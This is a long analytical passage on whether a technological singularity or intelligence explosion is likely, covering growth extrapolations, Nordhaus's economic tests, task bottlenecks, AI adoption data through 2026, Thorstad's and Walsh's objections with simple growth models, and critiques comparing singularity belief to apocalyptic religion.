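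Von Foerster and his co-authors gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years. That margin covered uncertainty in fitting the formula to the data, but not the chance that the formula would stop holding. Every date extrapolated from a historical curve, including Kurzweil's 2045 and Modis's 2033, has the same limitation. Such dates are weak even as statistical estimates, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) calls it almost impossible to estimate one reliably.

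A newer fit came into doubt sooner. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000, and predicted a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations' population estimate has already passed that level, although it runs slightly higher than the World Bank series Yakovenko used. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on two economists who expect the peak in 2056.

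### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists measure progress by output per hour of work, which is better than a list of milestones because inventions that matter should raise it. The economist Robert Gordon found in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that US output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014, even though computers improved enormously in the later period. He argues that growth slowed because electricity, the car, running water and modern medicine had transformed nearly every part of life, which could happen only once, while computers mostly changed communication, entertainment and office work.

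Some economists reply that the statistics miss the value of free services such as online search. Gordon answers that earlier statistics missed even more of the value of electric light and antibiotics. His figures show that faster computers do not automatically produce faster growth, but they are weaker evidence about machines that could replace the researchers and office workers who used those computers.

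In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked what it would take for computing to sharply accelerate economic growth. He concluded that it depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms replace so much labour with cheap machines that the machines' share of all income rises towards 100%. If it is below 1, production still depends on workers, and their scarcity limits growth.

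*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a typical run of Nordhaus's model in which the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Once machines do most of the work, output grows almost in proportion to the stock of machines. Each machine also produces more every year, so the same rate of saving pays for an ever larger increase in the stock. Growth therefore speeds up even though the pace of invention does not change.

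Nordhaus derived six signs that such an economy would show and checked them against US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Yes, but slowly |
| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an accelerating rate | No |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | No |
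| Computers and software become a larger part of the capital stock | Yes, but slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | No, it was slowing |

Futurism counts two positive results out of seven, because Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest, and found that they were not. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* likewise found little sign of a singularity in the results, apart from a modest rise in capital's share. Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and estimated that a singularity was unlikely before 2100. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers this conclusion as a possible check on forecasts about AI.

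The results describe the economy of 2015 well. The date is less certain because it comes from extrapolating slow trends from a period when computers could do few of the tasks that people did. If machines suddenly became able to do many more of those tasks, the elasticity itself would change. Nordhaus's projection, like von Foerster's, would then fit the past data well but no longer apply.

### Tasks that resist automation

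Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why even very capable machines might not cause explosive growth. They describe production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Machines made food cheap, for example, but people wanted only so much of it, so farming shrank to a small part of the economy and growth came to depend on everything else.

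Suppose a product takes ten hours of labour, and machines then do nine hours of that work at no cost. Output per worker rises tenfold. If the machines become a million times faster, output per worker does not rise further, because each product still needs an hour of human labour. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. AI research may have bottlenecks of its own, such as the time and computing power that experiments need.

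Continuing automation does not have to speed up growth. If machines take over half of the remaining work every thirty years, ten hours of work become five, then two and a half. Output per worker doubles every thirty years, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 2.3% a year. Aghion and his co-authors suggest that this is why growth has been fairly steady through two centuries of automation.

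They did not claim to rule out a singularity. In their model, growth rates can rise without limit if machines take over every task, and output can reach infinity in finite time if machines also take over the production of ideas. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. People may always want a human to do some of these, such as live performance, but it is less clear that the rest of the economy needs them as inputs.

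### Invention and adoption

Even when a machine can do a task, people still have to put it to use. This is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption can take decades even when invention is very fast.

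Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electric power. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, rearranged the production lines and trained workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow the adoption of AI further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

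The two later clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial, since they compare AI to electricity and the Internet. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid takeover that Pinker criticised. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if deployed soon. They still disagreed about how soon one would be built, and whether it would have to wait for the rest of the world to catch up.

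Their critics answer that software spreads faster than motors. By October 2025, less than three years after its release, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does. In an August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but workers used it during only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

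### The case for a jump in growth

Steady growth is recent, and Hanson argues that history contains two abrupt accelerations. By his estimates, the economy of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. After the invention of farming it doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution it has doubled about every 15 years. The first jump sped growth up by a factor of nearly 280 and the second by a factor of 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks that machines able to do human jobs could cause such a jump, because factories could produce new workers much faster than parents can.

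Two jumps are very little to generalise from, and the figures for prehistory are based on guesses about population. The pattern still shows that long stretches of steady growth have ended before. An economist in 1700 who predicted slow growth because growth had always been slow would have been wrong about the next century.

Models of explosive growth supply a mechanism. Let X be the stock of workers and machines, and A the level of technology, so that output is AX. If society invests a fraction s of its output in making more of both, then X′ = sAX. More workers also have more ideas, so suppose that A = X^ε, where ε is some positive number. This gives

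X′ = sX^(1 + ε)

which has the same form as von Foerster's equation and reaches infinity at a finite date. For most of history the workers were people. More food led to more children, who had more ideas, which led to more food. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argued that slower population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity by breaking this loop, and that AI could restore it by turning money directly into researchers.

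Birchenall takes the failure of von Foerster's forecast as a warning against treating a curve as a law. Alexander thinks it shows that one link in a real feedback loop broke, and that a machine could replace that link. Alexander's reading explains more, since it accounts for both the long acceleration and its end. But it gives no date, and it requires machines that can replace labour in every essential task, a condition that Aghion and his co-authors doubt will be met. Robots, mines and power stations also take time to build, even if their designers are very intelligent.

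In 2020 David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random variation to 12,000 years of world output, and his central projection reached infinity in 2047. But most of the early figures are guesses about population, and growth since the 1970s has been slower than the model predicts.

### Productivity and adoption in 2026

Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, defined explosive growth as growth in world output of 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. Growth had not come close to this rate by late 2026. In the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is the growth a full year would show if every quarter matched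 the third, and such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) reported 4.9% on this basis for the third quarter of 2025, when growth over the whole year was 1.9%.

Productivity growth has accelerated somewhat over a longer period, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. At the newer rate, output per hour doubles in 32 years instead of 47. The improvement began three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the whole explanation, and 2.2% is still below the 2.8% that Gordon found for 1920 to 1970. Growth also fell as the models improved, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

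The same release provides data for two more of Nordhaus's tests. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and Nordhaus said a singularity would lower it. Hourly pay grew by only 1.0% over the year after inflation, so there is no sign of rapid wage growth. The falling share is the most interesting of these results for believers in a singularity, but profits, rents and other changes unrelated to automation also affect it.

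AI use by firms is growing quickly from a low base. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. About 18% of firms reported using AI in early 2026, but by then the bureau had widened the question to cover any business use. Most firms were still not using AI more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, although larger firms were more likely to use it.

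So far the record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view much better than the prediction that the inventions of 2026 would transform the economy at once. The record would also look the same early in a slow but very large change, since productivity growth stayed low while factory owners were learning to use electricity.

However, national statistics would probably give little warning of an intelligence explosion. It could begin inside a few AI companies, which employ a tiny share of the workforce and do not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. These companies are already far ahead of the rest of the economy in adopting AI. Clark's figure of nearly ten times as much code from Anthropic's researchers is from the same year that output per hour across American business rose by about 2%.

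## The view that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns

For an intelligence explosion to start inside an AI company, its machines would have to do AI research, and each improvement they found would have to help them find the next one sooner. Some sceptics accept that machines may match or even surpass people, but think that each further gain will take so much more effort than the last that self-improvement slows down.

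Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, took this view in 2016. He expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but gave six arguments against runaway growth in intelligence. The fullest recent case is the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim about growth. Because the best-known argument that AI will destroy humanity relies on that claim, he calls that argument into question too.

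### The burden of proof

Thorstad starts with how much growth the thesis requires. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most defenders expect faster growth than that. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim with a low initial probability, so believers need strong evidence for it and cannot just show that nothing rules it out. Fast growth also has to last, and it often does not, as the failed forecast of an infinite population in 2026 showed.

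A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, replied that world output has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so it would not be extraordinary for the pattern to continue. But growth over the last fifty years has been slower than hyperbolic models predict, which weakens this reply. Thorstad is right that believers bear the burden of proof. How much proof they need depends on what an explosion would require, which is best examined through his second reason for doubt.

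### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

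His main example is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling every two years, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Output per researcher fell by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). The steady curve that Kurzweil and others extrapolated came from a rapidly growing workforce.

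Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in a 2011 article disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought human-level AI software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They expected this understanding to come far too slowly to meet Kurzweil's date.

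Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon was writing about brain scanning, but large language models support the point better. Engineers trained them without a theory of the brain and still cannot fully explain how they work. The complexity brake may slow neuroscience as much as Allen and Greaves expected but slow AI less.

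Thorstad argues that machines could not escape the problem by being better researchers, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them. He makes an exception for the part of the decline in human researchers' productivity that comes from having to learn more before they can contribute, since machines handle large stocks of knowledge well. This exception covers much of what Allen and Greaves meant by their "complexity brake."

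### When harder ideas still lead to an explosion

Thorstad argues that even a mild decline in research productivity becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. But if AIs do the research, the number of researchers also compounds. A simple growth model shows which effect is larger.

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be the total research effort to date. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times A doubles when R doubles, so A is proportional to R^r. Now suppose that AIs do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research each month, so R′ is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of R:

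A′/A = r · R′/R ∝ A/R

Since R is proportional to A^(1/r), this becomes

A′/A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

This has the same form as Sandberg's equation. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |
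| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 1,023 years |

With r = 2, successive doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. With r = 0.5, the tenth doubling alone takes 512 years.

Ideas get harder to find in every row of this table. With r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the AIs do research twice as fast, so it takes less time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so it takes longer even with twice the workforce. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if the research needed for each doubling more than doubles every time. The commenter on Thorstad's paper made the same point, and it is the most important reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find.

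Under Moore's law, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while annual research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If total effort to date grew at about the same rate, r for chip density was around 5. Economists' standard example of diminishing returns was therefore far above the threshold for an explosion. No explosion followed because people did the research, and denser chips did not produce more people to do it.

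We can't infer r for AI software from any of this. The post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the expert disagreement to flawed data and models behind existing estimates.

Forethought made the case for a software explosion in 2025, arguing that better software lets existing chips run more and better AI researchers. That gives the loop in the model a plausible mechanism, with a short delay at each step. Tom Davidson, who had by then moved to Forethought, later simulated with a colleague how far and how fast such an explosion would go. One commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a post about the simulation, complained that their paper did not make clear enough how crude its estimates were. The complaint is reasonable, because a small error in r can turn six years into twenty-five in a model like this.

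### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The model also assumes that every part of the research speeds up together. Thorstad's third reason for doubt is that some part probably will not. If nine tenths of a process runs s times faster and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

This comes to 5.3 when s is 10 and to 9.2 when s is 100. As with the product that still needs an hour of human labour, the total gain never exceeds tenfold.

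Even with a high r, such a bottleneck would eventually end the acceleration, though progress would continue. Suppose r is again 2, and a tenth of the time each piece of research once took can never be shortened. If speed is held constant within each doubling for simplicity, the doubling time falls from 12 months to about 7. It then lengthens again, because each doubling still needs 41% more research and the speed has nearly reached its ceiling. The tenth doubling takes more than two years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about ten and a half years with the bottleneck and 3.3 without it.

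Thorstad suggests that the bottleneck might be algorithms or hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, and some of these may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations. Forethought's argument avoids the hardware problem by assuming that the chips stay the same, but AI researchers, human or not, also need chips to run their experiments. With more efficient software, an experiment of a given kind needs less computing power, and clever researchers may learn more from small experiments. But if the important experiments have to be large, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

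Thorstad's fourth reason is that hardware faces physical limits. When he wrote, the smallest transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly risked overheating the chip, and a new chip factory cost billions of dollars. He concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles of this kind. That is surely true, but it leaves the timing open, and a limit on transistor size doesn't restrict what software can do with existing transistors.

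Walsh makes a similar argument from the limits of intelligence, though he sees no reason to think that human intelligence is either near the limit or far below it. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to all six of Walsh's arguments, Yampolskiy (2017) answers that the limits may be too distant to have any noticeable effect. Yampolskiy's guess seems better, at least for abilities such as mathematics and programming, because the human brain evolved under constraints that engineers can avoid.

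Walsh argues from computational complexity that some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers barely help. Suppose a computer has just enough time to check every order in which a salesman could visit 20 cities. A computer a million times faster could manage only 24. In practice, delivery planners use good shortcuts that find nearly the best route very quickly. Walsh concedes this but replies that the quality of shortcuts has limits too. The argument also covers undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case. Yampolskiy points out that a superintelligence would not have to solve these. People cannot solve them either, so a machine could fail at them and still be far better than people at everything else.

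### Whether cleverer machines design better ones

Thorstad and Walsh doubt the link between being intelligent and being able to create intelligence. Chalmers had defended it by arguing that Turing was only slightly more talented than an average person but achieved far more. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that it cannot show the pattern will hold through many generations of machines.

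He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. In design ability alone, the gap between Turing and the average person is hard to call small, and the machines Turing designed could not design anything. These objections succeed, so the example gives Chalmers's thesis very little support, though the thesis may still be true.

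Walsh describes a similar confusion between getting better at a task and getting better at improving, and he considers this distinction one of the strongest arguments against the singularity. In the years before he wrote, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved their learning algorithms, which people still had to refine by hand. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn. Yampolskiy calls this argument probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, but he answers that a superintelligence would by definition outperform people at AI research too.

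That answer is correct but does not explain how a machine gets that far. A better one is that machines can now learn to do AI research. A language model that writes programs and runs experiments can contribute to the design of its successor, which a speech recogniser cannot do. Walsh's distinction still matters for such systems, because a model might speed up the routine work without getting any better at finding the ideas that make the next model superior.

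Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, had earlier described how such a process can stall. A program that makes other programs run faster can work on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would find nothing left to change. It would run faster but be no better at finding ways to speed programs up. A more ambitious system would also have to judge whether its successor was an improvement, and Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above one's own.

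Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to people, and the history of science should make us suspicious of any theory that gives humans a special place. Yampolskiy replies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can, so human-level intelligence is universal in a way that lower levels are not. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be universal in the same sense, and laptops do not cause intelligence explosions. The human level matters because people currently do the AI research, so a machine that can do their jobs would allow a company to add researchers by adding computers.

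### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom describes the whole process with one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to produce one more unit of intelligence. If the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and its intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. Reaching infinite intelligence after 18 months requires assuming instead that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence.

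Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI is an emulated brain, engineers could make quick improvements to it. A system could absorb far more information, such as the contents of the Library of Congress. It could also run on more or faster hardware. Thorstad considers these three reasons plausible but finds nothing in them to suggest that the gains would be large enough or last long enough for an intelligence explosion. The other two reasons are that one clever insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, and that a system might start improving itself quickly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says these merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

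He is a little too dismissive of the library. He writes that humanity already has all those books and that they have helped us only so much. But no human can read them all, and language models acquired most of their abilities by training on vast amounts of text. The gain was much larger than his remark suggests, though it did not produce superintelligence.

Bostrom argues that recalcitrance falls by appealing to Moore's law, and supposes that computing systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, and that the capacity of chips is not the same as intelligence.

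The first correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for a fixed amount of improvement, not for a doubling. Between 1971 and 2014 chips became more than two million times as dense, while the research effort behind them grew 18-fold. The effort needed to fit another thousand transistors onto a chip therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes much the same point about Bloom and colleagues, arguing that it is unsurprising that researchers have to work harder to double a density that has already grown 32-million-fold than to double the original one. Even after the correction, Bostrom's formula would give hyperbolic growth if intelligence were proportional to chip density, and his argument depends on whether it is.

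Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, drew attention to a case that Bostrom leaves out, in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence. If I is intelligence and the other letters are positive constants, the formula becomes

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I grows, the right-hand side approaches a/c. Intelligence then rises by about the same amount every year, and nothing explodes.

To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall examined prediction, an ability that any planner needs. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs from data can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better initial assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose these before seeing any data. It can also get better data, but it has to collect them from the outside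 world. Benthall concluded that a system cannot improve its predictions much by rewriting itself alone.

The conclusion is sound for a program that can't get new data or hardware, but an AI company can get both. It buys chips, and it can test a new training method by running experiments on computers, without needing telescopes or clinical trials. Benthall's limits on accuracy and speed apply even to a perfect system, so they are weak evidence of how much an imperfect one could improve. He does not regard the argument as decisive, and suggests that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

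### More computing power and smaller gains

Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to that number, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which hardly anybody believes. On this view, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

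This is a good argument against Kurzweil's habit of inferring intelligence from hardware trends, and against Bostrom's use of Moore's law. As an argument about growth in intelligence itself, it depends on the units used to measure intelligence. Programmers measure chess strength in Elo points. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should score ten times as many points as the weaker player, and an 800-point lead means a hundred times as many. A program that gains 400 Elo points every decade is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade, which is exponential growth. Walsh had warned that exponential growth becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

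Thorstad invites believers to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate is METR's estimate of the length of task an AI can complete, which rose about 180-fold in the two years to early 2026. This rise shows that exponentially growing inputs can yield more than a linear gain, on a measure closer to an AI researcher's work than chess is. It does not show that ability grows faster than the inputs, because developers were also spending far more on computing power each year.

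Adapting an example from Vinge, Walsh also argues that making a dog think much faster would be unlikely to enable it to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, which is true but a weak argument. Walsh is right that speed cannot replace a missing ability, but the example has little bearing on a machine that already has the ability, like Aaronson's sped-up Einstein.

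### An explosion that stops

Like Chalmers, Walsh points out that self-improvement could go on forever and still produce only a small total gain, if each step is half the size of the last. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as they do in the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

The mathematics is correct, but the series grows very slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. A machine that had added one term every second since the Big Bang would have reached about 41. Yampolskiy has shown that diminishing gains can add up without limit, but an explosion also requires them to come quickly, and the growth model is a better guide to their speed than the series.

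His other reply is more useful to believers. In his 2015 paper he accepted that self-improvement must eventually hit physical limits, but thought we are probably very far from them, so a process that stopped there would still look to us like the creation of a superintelligence. In the growth model, r would fall from 2 as the best ideas ran out, and the explosion would end when r dropped below 1 or a bottleneck began to limit growth. If that happened after ten doublings, a company whose chips could at first do the work of 1,000 researchers would have chips that could do the work of a million.

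In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complained that some believers now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI merely grows until it reaches roughly the human level, and deny that they ever claimed more. He thinks they give up too much by settling for this. He is entitled to hold people to what they wrote, but Forethought still predicts accelerating growth, so its argument is not a retreat of this kind. Thorstad acknowledged in the interview that some people have answered him with their own growth models.

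Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the acceleration has to be "sustained", when a few days might be enough. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not the kind of break in history the thesis predicts. The commenter thought the break would come as soon as humans were no longer the most intelligent agents on Earth, however long growth continued afterwards. The singularity thesis, as defined, requires machines to far surpass humans, not just overtake them. But a limited number of doublings could be enough if they took AI that far.

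The growth model cannot show whether machines would become much smarter than people, because it measures how much research they do and not how intelligent each one is. The commenter who defended such models admits that they do not establish that any machine will be orders of magnitude smarter than a person. The models do suggest that machines could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people. A million copies of a good researcher might discover how to build something far better than any of them, or they might only use up the remaining ideas sooner.

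## The view that the singularity is a faith or a sales pitch

People expected an intelligence explosion long before anyone modelled how AI research grows, so some critics ask where the belief comes from and who benefits from it. They call it a religion in scientific language, an ideology that justifies the technology industry's power, or a way to sell products. Each charge could be true without the others, since a person can promote the singularity to sell products without believing in it.

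### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

The religious charge often takes the form of a joke. The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" alludes to the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison seriously. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) examined popular books on robotics and AI and found in them the main elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. His chief examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe a further parallel, a history that ends in two stages. The last column of the table applies the same comparison to Good's argument.

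| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Human bodies learn slowly and die | – |
| What changes it | God's plan, soon | Technological evolution, soon | A machine that designs better machines |
| The new world | A purified kingdom | A virtual world of minds that spreads through the universe | – |
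| What people become | Immortal, in glorified bodies | Immortal, as minds copied into machines | Far less intelligent than the machines |
| The dead | God raises them | Machines re-create them | – |
| Two stages | Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its destruction | Technology makes Earth a paradise before machines replace biological life | – |
| Judgement | God defeats the wicked | – | – |

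Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas closely match religious belief, and Kurzweil is open about this. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, quotes Kurzweil describing his work as a "spiritual quest". According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil also hopes that an AI will re-create his dead father from DNA and the memories of people who knew him. The biggest difference is that nobody in Kurzweil's future suffers for having been wicked.

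Good's argument resembles the ancient texts much less closely. He opened his 1965 paper with something like a promise of salvation, that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but his reasoning about machines that design better machines does not rely on it. The ancient texts also treat the end as God's fixed plan, whereas Chalmers qualifies every step of his version of the argument with "unless something prevents it".

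Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison with religion to people who fear AI. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds both digital gods and threats of damnation in the industry. The comparison only partly fits the pessimists, because they predict destruction with no paradise afterward, and many of them are trying to prevent the destruction.

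In a 2011 review of Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Gray compared his ideas with those of the Gnostics, who thought that humans were souls condemned to live in a dark material world, and of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected matter to become ever more conscious until the universe was a single self-aware being. Gray's best objection is about biology. Kurzweil presents technology as the next step in an evolution towards greater order and intelligence, which he calls the purpose of the universe. But natural selection has no purpose. It favours whatever reproduces, and many parasites have evolved into simpler forms than their ancestors. Darwin's theory therefore gives no reason to expect intelligence to keep rising. This weakens Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns but not Good's argument, because engineers, unlike natural selection, have purposes.

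### What the religious likeness can prove

Gray grants that these resemblances do not refute Kurzweil by themselves. The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler found correct laws of planetary motion while looking for a divine harmony in the heavens.

H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* is an even closer case. In it, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors found a peaceful world government. A critic could have pointed out that destruction followed by a new age is an old religious plot. Atomic bombs still arrived in 1945, but no world government followed. Similarly, the machines of the singularity might arrive without bringing salvation.

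In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci notes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asks why anyone should believe the one about the singularity. That track record is a good reason to distrust confident dates and promises of paradise, but a weaker reason to dismiss warnings of extinction, because nobody would be left to record that such a warning had been correct.

Geraci also says the likeness to religion is imperfect, because engineers can measure progress in computing, which is better evidence than a religious vision. But that progress still hadn't impressed him when he wrote the essay in 2018. Kurzweil was then leading a team at Google whose software suggested quick replies to emails, and Geraci thought the step from there to godlike machines was far larger than believers in the singularity admitted. The step has looked smaller since AI systems began solving famous mathematical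 problems, but immortality is hardly any closer.

The comparison does weaken the evidence from eminent believers. If people badly want to escape death, their confidence that technology will soon let them do so should persuade nobody else, so the arguments for the singularity have to be judged on their merits.

Geraci wanted less to refute the forecasts than to get their religious content debated, because the forecasts influence how governments and companies spend money. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, opened on a NASA campus with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

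He also argued that the Western story is optional. In Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. People there could accept robots as part of an already sacred world without expecting them to bring it to an end. The Japanese case suggests that religion shapes what people hope for from machines, but it has no bearing on how fast an AI could improve its own software.

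### Determinism and human agency

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the religious comparison too. Geraci quotes his complaint that singularity books are as common in computer science departments "as Rapture images are in an evangelical bookstore". But his main objection is political. Lanier rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and people can only adapt to it. In his view, people who accept that idea give up their influence over what engineers build and often their pay.

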